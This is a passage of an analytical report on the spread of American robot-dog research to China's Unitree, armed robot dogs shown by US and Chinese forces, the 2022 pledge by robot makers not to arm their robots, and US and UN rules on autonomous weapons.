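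Katz had joked early on that he would like to buy his own design from China for less than it cost him to make, and he called the copies "a dream outcome for the project".

### Wang Xingxing and Unitree

Unitree is a separate case from the AliExpress copies. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, learned from American research before Katz wrote his thesis. As a graduate student at Shanghai University, he built a small electric quadruped called XDog, which IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* (2016) showed in March 2016. It had twelve motors and a force sensor in each foot, a kind of sensor the MIT design was meant to make unnecessary. Wang told the magazine that Marc Raibert was his idol and that Boston Dynamics' papers had helped him.

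Martina found that Wang's 2016 master's thesis cited MIT's work on the earlier Cheetahs and the Army-funded Penn paper. Wang called the MIT laboratory's contributions "pioneering" and set out design principles consistent with them. He wrote that his findings might have uses in defence and security as well as in families and education.

Wang founded Unitree in 2016, and its first product, Laikago, followed in 2017. The Engineer's *Meet China's answer to Big Dog* described Laikago as simpler than Boston Dynamics' machines, with no cameras or laser scanner, and steered by a person with a remote control. Laikago and its successor, AlienGo, cost tens of thousands of dollars and sold mainly to laboratories. Prices then fell, with the Go1 starting at $2,700 in 2021 and the Go2 at $1,600 in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

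Katz told Martina that the dimensions of the Go series were almost identical "to the millimeter" to the Mini Cheetah's. Joao Ramos, who worked in the same laboratory, said that Unitree had copied the robot's shape, structure and design. Kenneally said the Army-funded project became "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale". Jaret Riddick, a former Army Research Laboratory director who had overseen the project, agreed that Unitree had taken over the market it helped to create.

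These witnesses are well placed to know, but they are also judging the influence of their own work. Kenneally now runs a competitor of Unitree. Katz is the most persuasive, because he welcomed the copies and decided against making actuators himself, so he has little to gain from the claim. Still, Reuters published no measurements, and nobody has described how a dismantled Go1 compares with a Mini Cheetah, as Katz did for the Dogotix robot. Unitree did not respond to Reuters, but it says on its website that it independently developed its motors, gearboxes and controllers. That can be true even if the robot's layout came from MIT.

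The similar gear ratios are weak evidence that Unitree drew on the US research. Understanding AI reports that Unitree's ratio is 6.33:1, close to Katz's 6:1 and the Cheetah's 5.8:1. But 5.8:1 was the largest ratio Kim's team could get from one standard stage of commodity gears, so any engineer who wants a wide motor and one cheap gear stage will also end up near 6:1.

Wang's citations show that he knew and used the published American principles by 2016. The Go series likely also took its proportions from the Mini Cheetah, based on the accounts of two people who helped develop that robot and its actuators.

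### Production and prices

Ramos credited Unitree with "proper engineering" in turning a laboratory design into a mass product, and the robots' construction supports this. The engineering firm Simplexity took apart a Go2 and found that all twelve joints use the same motor, which reduces the number of different parts, and that a user could replace a leg in under a minute. Unitree makes its own motors, gearboxes and laser scanners. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Unitree's motors cost as little as 30 to 40 percent of what Western equivalents cost. A motor specialist at another robot company told Understanding AI that they also wear out sooner.

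Government tax credits and purchases by public institutions helped Unitree, though nobody has quantified this support. The many suppliers of motors, gears and magnets near its base in Hangzhou also helped.

In 2025 Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds and 5,500 humanoids. The quadrupeds brought in about $104 million, or nearly $5,800 each on average, far less than an industrial robot costs. The humanoids brought in about 24 percent more. The G1, a cheaper successor to the company's first humanoid, starts at $13,500 for a version with 23 motors. Understanding AI suspects that years of making actuators for dogs gave the company a head start. Total revenue reached almost 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 and about 1.15 billion in the first half of 2026, up 49 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Unitree listed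 on the Shanghai stock exchange on August 19, 2026, and its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day.

The Go2 is cheap but limited. A writer for Understanding AI walked one home uphill in 30-degree heat and watched its internal temperature reach 84 °C. It collapsed near the front door, from either overheating or an empty battery. The writer answered "not much" when people asked what the robot was useful for.

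American researchers have been among the main beneficiaries. Xuesu Xiao, a roboticist at George Mason University whose laboratory has four Unitree dogs, said that ten years ago only the few groups able to build a quadruped could study how one walks. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from buy-American rules for two Unitree Go2s, on the grounds that US firms did not make enough robots of satisfactory quality, though Martina could not establish whether it bought them. By then the Chinese armed forces were also interested in Unitree's dogs, and state television has shown one firing a rifle.

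### Ghost Robotics

The Penn research also produced an American company, Ghost Robotics, through which Kenneally took the work to market. Its first customer was the Navy command that oversees the SEALs. The company's robot dog, the Vision 60, does surveillance and search work in harsh conditions, mostly for military and other government users.

Ghost had shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s by August 2026, so Unitree sold eighteen times as many quadrupeds in one year as Ghost had in its history. The Vision 60 costs upwards of $165,000, at least 65 percent more than Unitree's most comparable robots, the larger B series, which cost less than $100,000 in the United States. Small production runs and rugged construction might explain most of the difference. The Vision 60 also costs about a hundred times as much as the cheapest Go2, but that is a very different product.

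Ghost also relied on Chinese motors until about two years before Martina's report, when it moved that supply to South Korea. Some of its components still come from China, and Kenneally said Chinese magnets were hard to eliminate. In 2024 the South Korean arms maker LIG paid $240 million for 60 percent of Ghost, the main American company to build on the Army's research.

Boston Dynamics' Spot comes from a different technical line. Two of the motors in each leg have 51:1 gearing, which makes the joints precise and strong but the gearbox more expensive. Spot starts at around $75,000 and carries heavier loads than the Go2. Military money also paid for Spot's predecessors, but Unitree did not copy Spot's legs, and the commercial success of the MIT design does little to show whether Boston Dynamics lost anything to China.

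### Would secrecy have helped?

Martina found nothing underhanded in Unitree's use of the research, since the findings were public. None of the American researchers he interviewed wanted such work kept secret. They wanted the United States to help companies turn research into products faster. Most of the experts supported the US ban on imports of future foreign-made models, which took effect in July 2026, but did not think the ban would build an industry.

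Researchers have a professional interest in open publication, so their agreement alone is weak evidence. The dates are better evidence. To keep the principle from Wang in 2016, the US government would have had to restrict the Penn paper and the Cheetah papers, the first of which appeared in 2012. No one could buy a robot dog of this kind when those restrictions would have been needed. Even after his 2018 thesis, Katz saw no market for his actuators. Restricting the papers would also have kept the work from ANYmal's designers, Naver and American start-ups.

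A narrower restriction might have covered only circuit files and part numbers, leaving scientists free to publish the principles. The Dogotix robot's nearly unchanged electronics suggest that those files saved the copiers work. But withholding them would probably have delayed the copiers by only months, because the Hackaday listing and the teardown both show that Chinese engineers could redesign the parts they lacked. It would also have defeated the purpose of the thesis, which was to let other laboratories build the machine.

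The research was equally available in Boston and Hangzhou, and manufacturers in Hangzhou acted on it. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, called this a "dropped ball" and blamed American venture capital's preference for software. Riddick said the Army project did start a US quadruped industry, which then lacked support for large-scale production.

### Economic studies of defence research

One robot's history cannot show whether defence research usually leaks abroad or benefits the country that funds it, but economists have estimated both effects across many industries. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on French firms. Governments may fund industries that are already thriving, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. The economists therefore relied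 on changes in national defence research budgets, which follow wars and politics more than the prospects of any one industry, and predicted each industry's share from its past funding.

They estimated that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads companies in the same industry to spend about 4.3 percent more of their own money on research. They also found that more government-funded research in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries.

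Unitree fits that pattern, although China is not an OECD member and the study measured research spending, not who ends up selling the product. The study makes the spread of quadruped research abroad look ordinary, but it cannot show how much of Unitree's growth came from American funding.

A study of US Air Force grants to small firms gives some support to the researchers' proposed remedy, faster commercialisation. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared applicants that narrowly won a grant with applicants that narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike apart from the grant, so later differences between them probably result from it. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified the product it wanted, while in open ones it invited firms to propose any technology that might be useful. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of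 later venture capital by roughly 5 percentage points, and its chance of a later defence contract outside the grant programme by 7 or 8 points. Winning a conventional competition had no comparable benefit.

Those gains are useful for a start-up like Ghost, and they suggest that the wording of an agency's call affects what reaches the market. They are small compared with the gap in production. A grant can help a robot company find investors or a first military customer, but Ghost already had both and was still looking for a supply of magnets from outside China.

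## Armed robot dogs, company pledges and weapons rules, 2021 to 2026

Ghost Robotics, which commercialized the Army-funded Penn research, supplied a robot dog that appeared with a rifle at a US trade show in 2021. Over the next four years, the US Marines and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also showed armed robot dogs. Unitree had built several of them, although it publicly promised in 2022 not to arm its robots.

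In every case where the controls have been described, a person operated the robot remotely. This affects which rules apply, because most of the debate about regulation concerns weapons that choose their own targets.

### A trade show and a rocket test in the United States

On October 11, 2021, SWORD Defense, a Nevada gun company, unveiled a remote-operated rifle mounted on a Ghost Vision 60 robot dog at the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army in Washington (SWORD Defense, 2021). The company also offered the weapon for aircraft, boats and fixed posts.

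A product card that circulated on the show floor promised accurate fire out to 1,200 metres, but Ghost told The War Zone for *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* that it had not provided the card. The company also stressed that a person fully controlled the weapon, which had no autonomous functions. The US Air Force was already using unarmed Ghost robots to help guard a base in Florida, which shows demand for robot sentries, but not for armed ones.

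On September 9, 2023, a Marine training group and the Office of Naval Research launched an anti-tank rocket from a robot dog at Twentynine Palms, California. The officer in charge, First Lieutenant Aaron Safadi, said the purpose was to let a Marine stay behind cover and work the safeties and trigger remotely while the weapon moved closer to its target (Bray, 2023, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center*).

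Bray called the machine a "robotic goat" and did not name its maker. Vice identified it as a Unitree Go1, which anyone could buy on Amazon for about $5,000. In the Marines' video, a member of the research office said the robot was a test platform and not something they would issue to troops.

A caption on the Marines' photograph described a test of the robot's ability to "acquire and prosecute targets". That overstates the test, because the robot sat still while it fired. The test showed that the launcher could be fired remotely, but it did not show whether a Go1 could carry one across rough ground and fire it accurately in a fight.

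### The China-Cambodia exercises

Chinese state television had shown rifle-carrying robot dogs by November 2023, when China held a joint exercise with Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, according to CNN (2024). The robots drew worldwide attention the following May, during the Golden Dragon exercise in Cambodia. AFP's *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills* (2024) reported that more than 2,000 troops took part, 760 of them Chinese. A two-minute film by the state broadcaster CCTV showed a remote operator making a robot dog walk, hop, lie down and move backwards. In one drill, the robot fired its rifle and led infantry into a mock building.

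The armed robot dog in the PLA's 2024 exercise with Cambodia was a Unitree B1. Many reports named only the maker, and later accounts mentioned both the B1 and the smaller Go2. Majumdar reports in *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* that the PLA brought a reconnaissance robot of about 15 kilograms and another of about 50 kilograms that could also strike targets. Army Recognition's *Chinese Army Demonstrates Machine Gun-Equipped Robotic Dogs in Joint Exercise with Cambodia* places the rifle on the heavier one. Unitree lists the B1 at about 50 kilograms, and Reuters' Martina describes a modified B1 firing an assault rifle on Chinese state television. The lighter robot was probably a Go2, which state television has also shown alongside Chinese troops.

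A soldier in the film said that the robot could replace people in reconnaissance, identifying the enemy and striking targets, but the footage does not show that it could do so in combat. The larger robot fired its weapon on a shooting range and entered a building that its operators knew, and nobody was shooting back or jamming its radio link. CCTV said the smaller, unarmed robot could plan its own routes and avoid obstacles, but the Global Times, a state newspaper, described soldiers steering it through a mock street by remote control.

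The Global Times also quoted an unnamed expert who argued that armies do not usually take new equipment to joint exercises until it is fairly mature. That is a reasonable inference about reliability, but an anonymous source in a state newspaper is weak support for it.

### The armed Go2 and the "robot wolves"

In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". A robot with a rifle ran beside soldiers and hit a target, and a close-up showed the logo of Unitree's Go2, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks. That July, a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of two more armed Unitree dogs, one with a rifle and one that launched a rocket across an athletics field. State media said that students, teachers and a military training team developed the display together.

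In August 2025, CCTV presented a new generation of armed robot dogs, made by a Chinese company other than Unitree. According to The Star's *Dogs of war*, CCTV described them as "wolf" robots meant to approach an enemy stealthily, shoot precisely and cope with rough terrain, sparing soldiers the most dangerous work. In October, Chinese media showed them in mock beach landings. Such broadcasts cannot establish how often the robots miss, fall over or lose contact with their operators.

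Some Chinese units other than demonstration teams now have robot dogs. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, an analysis from India's Shiv Nadar University, finds that since 2024 the PLA's ground force has introduced modified Go2s and robot wolves in all major formations of the Western Theatre Command, which faces India. Exercises are good evidence that a formation has some of these robots, but poor evidence of how many it has or how well they work in a Himalayan winter.

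DW found that a widely shared clip of humanoids at shooting practice was AI-generated. Posts on X had described it as a Unitree test or a Chinese exercise. The evidence for the armed robot dogs of 2023 to 2025 is stronger because the armed forces or state broadcasters released the pictures themselves.

### Russia and Ukraine

In 2022 Russian media showed a Unitree Go1 robot dog with a rocket launcher. Unitree co-founder Chen Li told the South China Morning Post that the company was not aware of military uses in Russia. Unitree said it could not trace how the robot had got there, and blamed resellers. This is evidence of an armed robot dog in Russia, but not of one fighting in Ukraine.

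Most documented uses of robots in that war involve machines other than robot dogs. Reuters reporter Baptista described drones that use AI for navigation and targeting, and ground robots that carry supplies and retrieve casualties, but did not single out any with legs. Martina concluded in August 2026 that armies had not yet deployed walking robots widely on battlefields.

### What the companies promised in 2022

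In October 2022, six robotics organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics (the maker of ANYmal), Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Members of several of them had spent part of the previous year discussing the problem, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). In Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said the immediate reason was that individuals were making crude attempts to arm robots they had bought, and he feared that the public would stop trusting the technology.

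The full text, as in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, contains four commitments of very different strength:

- The companies will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that makes such robots possible.
- They will not support others in doing so.
- "When possible", they will review what customers intend to do with the robots.
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

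The first two are firm. The third depends on what a company considers possible, and a company can meet the fourth by studying a safeguard without ever installing it.

The signatories limited the scope of their objection, writing that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for national defence and law enforcement. They probably meant weapons such as armed drones, which many armies already had. Read literally, the sentence only describes what the companies object to, so it doesn't release them from their own promises. But it makes protesting awkward for them when an army arms a robot dog for what it calls self-defence.

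The term "general-purpose" leaves another gap, because a company could build a separate robot for soldiers and arm it. The signatories did not define weaponization, and a robot dog that carries no weapon can still help kill people by finding targets for artillery. The letter does not rule out military customers, so Boston Dynamics can sell Spot for bomb disposal without breaking the pledge. Ghost Robotics, whose business is mainly military, did not sign.

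### Why a maker cannot bind a later buyer

A pledge commits only the companies that make it. A maker can ban weapons in its sales contract, but that contract binds the first buyer. If a shop or distributor resells the robot, the next owner has usually agreed to nothing with the maker and can modify the machine. The letter provides for no inspectors or penalties.

A maker can still put some pressure on an offender by refusing repairs, spare parts and software updates, or by building in a way to disable the robot remotely. These measures work only if the maker knows which robot the offender has and the robot depends on the maker's services. Boston Dynamics, which already had a policy against arming its robots before the letter, can probably track its expensive Spots more easily than Unitree can track cheap robots sold in large numbers. In the Russian case, Unitree could not trace a single robot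 through its resellers.

Robot makers find armies harder to refuse than other owners. The Marines armed a Go1 eleven months after Unitree signed the letter, which gave the company no way to stop them. Chinese companies have even less room to object publicly. In March 2025, China introduced rules that restrict what people may publish about its military. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose details of the PLA's use of its robots even if it knew them.

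### Unitree's denials and the footage

| Date | Footage or report | Unitree's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Go1 with a rocket launcher, in Russian media | Unaware of military use; could not trace the robot |
| May 2024 | B1 firing a rifle, on Chinese state television | Says it does not sell to China's military |
| April 2025 | Go2 with a rifle, in a PLA video | Did not answer Kharon's questions |

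Unitree's statement on sales is compatible with the 2024 footage, because soldiers could have acquired a robot through a dealer or a university. The NZ Herald reported that nobody outside the PLA knew how it had obtained the one shown. There is no public evidence that Unitree itself put a weapon on a robot. YingYu Lin, who studies the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, saw the 2025 video as a sign of mutual understanding between the company and the army, but a visible logo is equally consistent with soldiers filming a robot they had bought.

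Unitree's university customers are more damaging to its position. Kharon found that at least eight held government or military licences for classified defence work. One was North University of China, which is known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, the university gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its Unitree purchase. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) also listed that university and the aerospace-focused Beihang University among the buyers.

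A university can use a robot dog for weapons research without mounting a gun on it, and this one may not have told Unitree its purpose. But Unitree had good reason to ask, because it had promised to review customers' intentions and this customer's specialism was public knowledge. Unitree has not explained what checks it made. The purchase is stronger evidence of a weak review than of a deliberate breach of its promise.

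### Where the signatories stand in 2026

| Signatory | Evidence of its position |
|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Still had the letter on its website in August 2026 |
| ANYbotics | Carries the full letter on its website, on an undated page |
| Unitree | Describes its robots as civilian, while armies have shown armed ones |
| Open Robotics | Published its support in 2022; later position unclear |
| Agility Robotics | Signed in 2022; later position unclear |
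| Clearpath Robotics | Signed in 2022; later position unclear |

Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* also invites other companies to join. The military and police jobs the company described to Congress in June 2026 were all unarmed, which is consistent with the letter. A page left online is weaker evidence of current policy than a new commitment, because a company can stop applying a policy without deleting the page.

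### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department has since updated it. The directive categorises weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how the weapons move.

Suppose a soldier sends an armed robot dog into a building. If the soldier spots a fighter on the camera and orders the robot to shoot that person, the weapon is semi-autonomous at most. If the robot can select and shoot people by itself while the soldier watches and can stop it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If it selects and shoots people with no further action by the soldier, it is autonomous. The robot's ability to climb stairs on its own does not affect which category it falls into.

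The robots that Ghost and the Marines showed fit the first case. Moving them to the second or third might take only new software or a new order. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius, an armed drone that could plausibly count as autonomous even though its operators reportedly still approve each attack.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. The Pentagon has not said how narrow a group must be, though Just Security suggests that "any hostile soldier" is probably too broad. This question is central for a robot dog searching a building, because an order to shoot anyone with a rifle would leave the robot to decide who fits the description.

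Three obligations apply to US forces:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.
- People who authorize or operate these weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

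The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* exempts certain uses from the approval rule. When the department updated the directive, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it bans no particular weapon and does not cover early research and field experiments. The Marines' rocket test was therefore outside the approval process both because it was an experiment and because a person fired the weapon. The ordinary law of war still applies to a soldier who fires by remote control.

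In mid-2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. On September 7, Baptista still described legal review, realistic testing and human judgment as US requirements.

### Human control and surrender

China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control, according to Baptista. It is unclear from this policy statement whether human control means approving each shot, watching with a stop button, or choosing where to send the robot. US policy has a similar weakness because nobody has formally defined its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials said in 2016 that they had kept the phrase flexible because the right level depends on circumstances.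 The US directive does, however, name the people who must approve a weapon.

The laws of war forbid attacks on fighters who are surrendering or wounded and out of the fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that autonomous weapons may not recognise surrender reliably, because surrender depends on context, conduct and intent. A fighter who lowers his rifle may be surrendering, reloading or helping a friend, and software that detects rifles has only part of the information needed to tell which.

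Identifying lawful targets is harder for an armed robot dog than for a missile aimed at a radar. Supporters want to use the dogs to search buildings, where they would meet people at close range, some of them civilians. The robots in DARPA's Triage Challenge could assess injuries from a few metres away, but they did not have to judge whether a casualty was still fighting.

Remote control leaves that judgment to a person working through a camera and a radio link. An enemy can jam the link, so the designers must decide whether the robot then stops or carries on alone. Drone makers have faced the same choice. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly find and strike targets without a radio signal. Jamming therefore makes human control most doubtful in the conditions where armies most want to use armed robot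 dogs.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, countries including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

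The delegates gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the call for a binding protocol, arguing that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

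The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Thöni has a point about procedure, because under the consensus rule the likely alternative was no drafting mandate. The ICRC's objection is about time, since the UN secretary-general had called for a binding instrument by 2026 and the experts will still be drafting in 2028, while armies buy and test the machines.

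A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not have covered the Ghost rifle or the Marines' rocket. It would matter for their successors, particularly if it included the ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people that Stop Killer Robots wants. Soldiers could still send in a rifle-carrying robot dog under such a ban if a person chose each target.

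## Chinese military contests, research and purchases, 2011 to 2026

Several of the armed robot dogs in Chinese military films were commercial Unitree machines, but by the time the films appeared, China's government had been funding its own walking robots for more than a decade. From 2011 the science ministry funded universities to build large quadrupeds, and from 2014 the army tested robots in contests. In the mid-2020s Chinese military institutions began studying humanoids and trying to buy them.

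### The 863 quadruped project

The 863 Programme was China's national fund for high-technology research, named after its founding date of March 1986. Kania (2017) told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the programme had funded research relevant to unmanned systems since the early 2000s. On October 20, 2010, its office for advanced manufacturing invited bids to build a "high-performance" four-legged robot. The call for proposals, *“高性能四足仿生机器人”主题项目申请指南* (863计划先进制造技术领域办公室, 2010), offered up to 45 million yuan, then about $7 million, for work from January 2011 to December 2013. DARPA's main contract for LS3, awarded in 2010, was worth more than four times as much.

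The targets were close to what Boston Dynamics had already done with BigDog.

| | Chinese target | BigDog's results |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's weight | 120 kg at most | 109 kg |
| Load | At least 50 kg | 50 kg typically, 154 kg once on flat ground |
| Speed | At least 4 km/h | 5.8 km/h trotting |
| Slope | At least 20° | 35° |
| Power | Hydraulic legs, power source on board | Hydraulic legs, petrol engine on board |

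The robot also had to trot, recover its balance after a sideways blow, and work without cables. The stated goal was to make China's quadrupeds among the world's best, and in 2010 BigDog was the obvious machine to measure them against. However, the call does not mention BigDog, and any engineer designing a walking machine to carry a soldier's load might arrive at a similar size.

This was contract research, with no race or prize. Bidders had to take on the whole project, which they could divide into at most ten parts, and an institution could normally join only one team. Beijing Institute of Technology was among the recipients. The project list of its Key Laboratory of Biomimetic Robots and Systems includes a "high-performance quadruped robot" project under the 863 Programme for the same three years, apparently worth about 3 million yuan.

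The call contains no military purpose and describes the work as a way to advance intelligent robotics. Yet *四足机器人发展现状与展望* (孟, 刘 and colleagues, 2015), a Chinese survey of the field, lists the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research university, among five Chinese universities that built hydraulic quadrupeds in 2013. The others were Shandong University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It is not clear how many of the five used 863 money. The American arrangement was nearly the reverse, with DARPA using a defence budget to pay for rescue robots.

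According to the survey, the Chinese machines were much faster and stronger than earlier Chinese quadrupeds with electric motors, but the United States had always led the field and its robots had already completed outdoor tests. Liu Jinchang of the science ministry's research centre, who co-wrote the survey, had been a contact person for the 2010 call. He had reason to present the programme as a success, which makes the admission that the United States was ahead more believable.

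孟 and colleagues also wrote that high-performance quadrupeds generally used hydraulics and that noise limited where such robots could go. The US Marines shelved LS3 over noise the same year. Unitree's robots, which later sold in the thousands, had electric motors, and Wang Xingxing developed them from his reading of American papers, so the company seems to have drawn little on the hydraulic machines. The state project's legacy was more likely a group of laboratories with experience of legged robots, some of which later entered the army's contests.

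### The "Overcoming Obstacles" contests

The PLA held its first contest for unmanned ground vehicles in September 2014. English-language reports translate the Chinese name of the series as "Overcoming Obstacles", "Crossing Obstacles" or "Conquer Obstacle". Army Recognition's *Chinese army organizes Crossing Obstacles 2020 competition for UGVs* (2020) reports that the army runs it every two years to help turn research on ground robots into equipment.

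| Year | Entrants or format | Part for legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First contest | Not specified |
| 2016 | 73 teams from 44 organisations, 22 in the final | One of five groups |
| 2018 | 136 teams under 61 lead organisations | Not specified |
| 2020 | 15 ground events announced | A support event for "bionic" robots |
| 2023 | Fifth contest, covering full scenarios, concepts and algorithms | Not specified |

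Popular Science's *China's Army Hosts An Autonomous Robot Contest* likened the 2016 event to DARPA's Grand Challenges. The format is similar, but DARPA does research and does not equip troops, while the PLA army's equipment department ran the Chinese contest. Kania believed that such departments set the requirements for the systems their service wants. Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs* describes the contest's aim as finding robotic technology that might suit service in the PLA.

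The 2016 contest began with a preliminary round in Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east, and ended that October outside Beijing. Its five groups covered self-driving cars, all-terrain vehicles, small tracked robots for searching towns, legged robots and cargo carriers. The legged robots had to carry supplies over simulated highland. Shandong University reached the final with a four-legged robot, and Beijing Jiaotong University with a many-legged one. The winner was a robot dog from the China North Vehicle Research Institute, part of the state arms maker Norinco.

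Su Bo, a deputy director at the institute, said in *Unmanned ground systems to multitask for Chinese army* (Chen, 2016) that work on the dog had begun in 2011. He planned a larger "robot yak" for transport and a smaller "robot goat" for scouting. He said soldiers in snowbound regions relied on real yaks and donkeys, which fall ill and need feeding. He also said that ten armed robot dogs could serve as storm troopers, and that the institute had given the military more than 20 options for equipping them, including mortars. He made these remarks seven years before state television broadcast armed robot dogs.

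Su, who was selling a product, claimed that the technology was "quite close" to published US standards. A year earlier, 孟 and colleagues had judged the United States to be well ahead. Chen wrote in the state newspaper China Daily that China's armed forces already used unmanned ground systems widely, but four months later Kania found only that the army had experimented with them and might start to field them. Robot dogs reached formations in China's western highlands from 2024, and some of them were modified Unitree Go2s.

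In the 2016 contest, one company's vehicle cut a tyre on a stone and got stuck in mud for over half an hour, because its engineers had not tried the mud road in the preliminary round. Another team had to find hidden dangerous goods by remote control but found none, because its radio signal failed behind concrete and shipping containers, which had also been absent from the preliminary round. That team's company normally built patrol robots for electrical substations. Like the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the contest exposed machines to conditions their makers did not control.

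Private firms became the largest group of entrants. In 2018, 26 of the 61 lead organisations were private companies, 14 were military and political colleges, 11 were research institutes and 10 were state-owned firms, according to *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018). This news report survives as a copy on a blog and attributes its figures to China's defence ministry. If the figures are right, the PLA was reaching well beyond its usual suppliers, which US officials claimed was one of the advantages of DARPA's prizes.

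The 2020 programme included underground reconnaissance and search, while DARPA was running its Subterranean Challenge. The PLA may have borrowed the idea, or both militaries may have independently wanted robots that could search tunnels.

CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 14 PLA contests announced in 2023 and 2024 and 18 national contests that Chinese media covered. More than half of the 18 concerned drones or defences against them. None of CSET's descriptions mentions legged robots specifically, and they were a minor interest compared with aircraft. The documents CSET reviewed are a small fraction of what the PLA published in those years, so CSET could have missed a contest for walking robots.

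Winning some of these contests may lead to a sale. Winners of one event for very cheap drones may enter procurement lists, and the organisers of a 2025 contest offered priority through a fast track for equipment. The US Congress similarly allowed procurement contracts as prizes in 2021. It is unclear whether the PLA has ever bought a legged robot because it did well in "Overcoming Obstacles". Kania noted that the PLA can choose among competing designs and reveals little about how it does so.

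### The 2023 plan for humanoids

In 2023 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its *Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots*, the country's first national plan for the industry. The ministry wanted Chinese firms to mass-produce humanoids by 2025 and have a secure supply chain by 2027. It divided the technology into a "brain" that perceives and plans, a "cerebellum" that controls movement, and the limbs. In 2024 seven ministries put humanoids first on a list of innovative products to promote, according to Defense One's *China’s military aims to harness the coming ‘ChatGPT for robotics’* (2025).

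A state-backed innovation centre in Beijing, led by the robot company UBTech, developed a humanoid called Tiangong that weighs 43 kilograms and can run at up to 12 kilometres an hour. The centre's technology chief said that Tiangong was meant to become an open platform for hardware and software. Such a platform would make it cheaper for any laboratory, including a military one, to enter the field, much as DARPA's Gazebo simulator did.

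The targets have since moved from making robots to using them. Under a 2026 programme described in eWeek's *China’s 2026 Plan*, the government wants 10,000 humanoids in regular work, in settings such as factories, hospitals and emergency response. That is nearly twice as many humanoids as Unitree sold in 2025. Local authorities had to submit plans by the end of June and report progress by the end of November.

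In October 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Humanoid Robots* described U.S. and Chinese firms as leading the field. In 2025, however, Chinese manufacturers shipped about 95 percent of humanoids worldwide, according to BofA Global Research figures that Baptista cites. Morgan Stanley's estimate of a 63 percent Chinese share, which Defense One reports, covers the supply chain rather than shipments.

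The PLA therefore does not need a special programme to get a humanoid body, because a unit can buy one from a catalogue as other customers do. Shipments do not measure how well the robots work, however, and the market is so young that shipping a few thousand machines makes a firm a leader. A Chinese analyst quoted in Defense One thought China's robot firms still lagged foreign rivals in precision, durability and reliability.

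### A standards committee with military members

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and standards between its civilian economy and its armed forces. The term is broad, but one concrete example is the National Humanoid Robot Standardization Technical Committee, which the industry ministry announced in November 2025. *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) identifies the committee's 65 members by name and employer.

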